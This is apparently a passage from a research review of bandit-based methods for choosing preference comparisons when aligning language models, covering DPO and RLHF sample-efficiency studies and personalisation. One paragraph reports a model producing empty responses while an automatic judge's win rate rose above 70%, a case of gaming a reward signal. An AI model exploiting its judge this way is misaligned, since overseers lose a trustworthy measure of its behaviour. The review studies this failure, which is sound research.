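| Reward over-optimisation | Three-response bandit for direct preference optimisation | Bandit alignment problem, hidden utility bandit |
| Irreversible changes | Dynamic-reward model with a permanent change in preferences | All the bandit testbeds |
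| A trained system with its own goals | None | All the models described so far |

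## How far do results from bandit testbeds carry over to real systems?

Researchers have tried several ideas from bandits on language models. Some rules for choosing comparisons cut the number of comparisons by up to 90%, but the ranking of these rules varies between studies. The growth rates of regret proved for bandits remain untested on language models, because the experiments measure only how often one model's responses beat another's.

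### Choosing comparisons actively

In most preference training, developers pick prompts and pairs of responses without considering how much a rater's answer would improve the reward model. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) treats this choice as a contextual dueling bandit in which the agent also picks the prompt. The agent estimates each response's chance of beating a random alternative. For every prompt, it makes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of this chance for the best response, then requests a comparison for the prompt where the two differ most. In simulations with ten random reward functions and 500 comparisons each, this rule had lower regret than choosing prompts at random.

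Mehta and colleagues had to change the rule for language models. A response made of random tokens would lose to almost anything, so they drew the random alternative from the model they started with. They also approximated the bandit's uncertainty estimates by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much its output varied. Their regret bound doesn't cover either change.

They trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B by direct preference optimisation (DPO), with GPT-4o-mini in place of human raters. They report gains of more than 13% over uniform random selection for the same number of comparisons, but call the results somewhat noisy because they had the resources for only a few runs.

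*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used random prompts and let the agent choose only which responses to compare. For each prompt, the agent picked two of 100 responses generated by Google's Gemini Nano. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the raters. Only the agent's own reward model learned from the simulated preferences, and in tests it picked the response it rated best from 100 new ones by Gemini Nano.

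The most successful rule, double Thompson sampling, comes from dueling bandits. It draws two plausible reward functions from an ensemble of ten small networks and compares the top response under each. With about 3,000 comparisons, it performed as well as choosing pairs at random did with 30,000. Dwaracherla and colleagues tuned the competing rules too, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the gap.

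Two familiar bandit problems also appeared. An agent with a single reward estimate and no measure of uncertainty did worse than double Thompson sampling. In one example, it settled on a response that the simulated raters preferred only 42.5% of the time and did not recover, much like a greedy bandit agent. Infomax, a rule that picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain under the ensemble, did very well early on but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept gathering information about poor responses.

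### What produces a tenfold saving?

Several of the same researchers returned to the problem two years later in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The team trained both a reward model and a language model, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma, and used a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro to simulate the raters. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their method performed as well as ordinary RLHF did with 200,000.

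That baseline collects all its comparisons from the original model. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that updated the model continuously while collecting comparisons but chose pairs at random from 16 responses, and it did much better than the baseline. The tenfold saving therefore comes partly from using responses from an updated model and partly from choosing which ones to compare.

The agent picks the pair of responses whose outcome varies most across an ensemble of 100 networks. This is essentially infomax, the rule that had fallen behind in 2024. It may have succeeded here because the candidates now came from an improving model, so fewer of them were poor responses that weren't worth studying. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, because it didn't include double Thompson sampling. Asghari and colleagues call their method information-directed, but unlike information-directed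 sampling in the bandit alignment problem, it doesn't weigh information against expected regret.

Continuous training also caused the language model's performance to collapse after some number of batches. A bandit with an exactly computed policy would not have this failure. Asghari and colleagues prevented it by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

They project that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion with ordinary RLHF, a thousandfold reduction. This extrapolates the curve for ordinary RLHF to 5,000 times its largest dataset. A tenfold reduction at 20,000 comparisons and a thousandfold reduction at a million imply that the number of comparisons ordinary RLHF needs grows roughly as the 2.2nd power of the number the new method needs. If the true power were 1.8, the reduction at a million would be about 230-fold, so small errors in the fitted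 curves make a large difference to the projection.

### When random choice does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest negative result. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, which collects comparisons of the current model's responses. Their active method first picks the prompts for which the model's responses are least predictable, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. Several reward models and versions of GPT-5 served as judges.

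The harmlessness test covered twelve combinations of model and judge. Active selection had the higher average win rate in six of them, and random selection in the other six. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection had the higher rate for all three models. The largest gap was for Qwen3-1.7B, at 85% for random selection and 66% for active selection.

Each average comes from only three runs. Where training was stable, win rates typically varied by about 3 points between runs, so the standard error of a difference between two averages was about 2.4 points, and a real gain of two or three points could have gone unnoticed. Oh and colleagues also tested only one active method. It measures how varied the model's responses are, which isn't the same as uncertainty about their value. A request for a poem can have many different good answers even if the reward model has no uncertainty about how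 good each one is.

Active selection did help prevent a rarer problem, in which the model collapsed. With a safety reward model as judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on standard benchmarks after training on random pairs, but almost nothing after training on actively chosen ones. The large average loss came from the collapsed runs.

The active method took 181 seconds per training cycle, compared with 9 for random selection. The extra time is hard to justify with an automatic judge but would matter much less with human raters. At an assumed price of \$10 per GPU-hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 48 cents, roughly the cost of one human comparison in the study of chatbot memory. The method would pay for itself if it saved one comparison per cycle, but these experiments give little reason to expect that it would.

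Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs work well because the current model's own responses are already informative. This fits the theory of greedy sampling, in which the policy's randomness provides enough exploration. It also fits the strong performance of random pairs when Asghari and colleagues updated their model continuously. Noise may be another reason. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which proposes its own selection method, predicts that different active methods will perform similarly on very noisy datasets.

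### Which pairs are worth comparing?

Active selection can help more when the candidate responses differ widely in quality. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated responses with 30 open-weight models from 12 families and used a large language model as the annotator. They tested random choice, three other simple heuristics, three dueling-bandit algorithms and two new rules designed to pair responses that differ greatly in quality. One of these rules draws two plausible reward functions, then pairs the best response under one with the worst response under the other.

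The new rules produced better training data than the heuristics or the dueling-bandit algorithms, and in some cases needed only a sixth as much data as standard datasets. A dueling-bandit algorithm that minimises regret avoids weak responses because showing them to a user does harm. But an annotator doesn't have to use the responses, and a clear contrast between a good and a bad one may be more useful for training. An algorithm can therefore achieve low regret and still be a poor choice for collecting data.

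Zhao and Jun (2026) recommend almost the opposite in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Their agent has to predict which response wins in every pair, so it concentrates on pairs where the winner is still unclear. Suppose there are ten unrelated pairs, nine with a reward difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule that reduces uncertainty evenly needs about 1,000 comparisons to get every winner right. Their rule needs about 110, because it soon stops sampling the nine easy pairs.

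Zhao and Jun argue that the usual score, the loss from the top-ranked response on the worst prompt, ignores mistakes further down the ranking. This criticism matters if the reward model is used to train a language model, since training may depend on the whole ranking, but less if it only picks the best of several drafts, the use Kang had in mind. Zhao and Jun found improvements on real preference datasets, but they leave open how a better reward model affects the final language model.

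The table compares the language-model experiments.

| Study | Models | Source of feedback | Baseline | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini | Random prompts and pairs | Gains of over 13% with the same number of comparisons |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Gemini Nano, not retrained | Reward model built on Gemini Pro | Random pairs | About a tenth of the comparisons |
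| Asghari and colleagues | Gemma 9B | Reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | RLHF without updates during collection | Less than a tenth of the comparisons |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Responses from 30 open-weight models | Large language model | Standard datasets and simple heuristics | As little as a sixth of the data |
| Oh and colleagues | Four models, 1.7B to 7B | Reward models and GPT-5 versions | Random pairs | No consistent gain |

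None of these experiments used people to answer the agent's questions. In both Google studies, the simulator that answered the questions also measured the final win rate, so the score couldn't reveal a flaw in the simulator. The 2024 simulator agreed with human raters on only about 75% of held-out comparisons. Its answers also followed the Bradley-Terry model, as the agent assumed.

Oh and colleagues show how misleading a judge's score can be. In one run, Gemma-2B gave empty responses to all 16 sampled prompts after 500 training steps, while its win rate according to the judge rose above 70%.

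### Learning one person's taste in a few questions

Personalisation is closer to the original bandit, because a single user can choose among a small set of responses. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) starts with a fixed pool of 20 to 40 generated texts or images. Its agent repeatedly shows the user the best candidate so far and the alternative that could still improve on it most. It stops when no alternative could be much better.

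The version with a guarantee needs too many answers to be practical. It keeps every set of preferences that fits the answers reasonably well, and its definition of "reasonably" is very generous. With two features, preference weights of total length up to 3 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula can't rule out any possible preferences until the user has answered at least 24 questions. (This is a calculation from the formula, not a figure in the paper.)

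Pădurean and colleagues therefore treat every answer as error-free. Each answer eliminates all the preferences that contradict it, so the agent narrows down the options much faster. They tested the method with simulated and real users and report that it works with few questions. But the guarantee no longer applies, because one mistaken answer can eliminate the user's true preferences. If a user answers correctly 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance of at least one mistake in ten answers.

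So the bandit was useful for choosing questions, but its proof allowed too much error for a short conversation. The comics study, another test with real people, was less encouraging because bandit algorithms that learned from readers' ratings did about as well as a fixed rotation.

### Is there a shared testbed?

Mehta, Dwaracherla, Melikidze and their colleagues all model their problem as a contextual dueling bandit, but they test their methods differently. Three of the language-model studies use prompts from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness with different models, judges and selection rules, so a tenfold saving in one study isn't comparable to a 13% gain in another.

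None of these five studies uses the bandit alignment problem, the hidden utility bandit or the assistive bandit. Jeon and Van Roy did build on the hidden utility bandit, but they changed the questions, the fees and the score. The three bandits also differ in size, length and scoring, so their results would not be comparable even for the same algorithm.

Research on when to stop paying for feedback has built more on earlier work. Tucker and colleagues, and later Schur and colleagues, compared their own rules with earlier ones, so readers can see whether the new rules are better. Kang also reused Wu and colleagues' simulation.

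Public code makes such comparisons easier, and Mehta, Oh, Melikidze, Pădurean and their respective colleagues have all released theirs. Asghari and colleagues report the largest saving, but it is among the hardest to check because their prompts come from an internal collection and they say they don't intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results.

### What a bandit study should report

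The disagreements between these experiments suggest what other researchers need to know in order to use a bandit result:

- The prior, and whether the test instances came from it. Results for a second distribution would show how much the agent relied on a correct prior.
- The query cost, with results for several values. Reporting computing time separately would also show when a complicated rule is worth using.
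- Performance at several horizons. If Dwaracherla and colleagues had stopped early, infomax would have looked much better than it did in the end.
- Exactly what counts as regret. Readers need to know whether the score includes responses shown only to annotators, whether it averages over prompts or takes the worst, and whether it includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy.
- Well-tuned baselines, including random choice with the same schedule of updates. This separates the benefit of choosing comparisons from the benefit of collecting fresh ones.
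- The number of runs and how much they varied, including any rare failures.
- The human model, including what the agent knows about it in advance.

The person who gives the feedback is easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues, who reviewed more than 100 papers that combine bandits with language models, divide a bandit system into six components: the objective, the arms, the environment, the reward signal, the sampling strategy and the decision rule. They include noisy feedback under the reward signal but don't list the person who gives it as a component.

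A study should also test its agent with a person who doesn't fit the assumed model. Suppose an agent searches 32 responses for the best one, and each correct answer rules out half of those that remain. If the agent assumes the person never makes mistakes, it stops after five questions. But if each answer independently has a 90% chance of being right, the agent finds the best response only 59% of the time. An agent that asks each question three times and takes the majority answer succeeds 87% of the time, but needs 15 questions. A test that used only an error-free person would favour the first agent and wouldn't reveal how often it fails when people make mistakes.

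Chan and colleagues' test of mismatched robots and learners in the assistive bandit is a good template for studies of language models. These studies could train a model with one judge, evaluate it with others, and then check a sample of the results with people.
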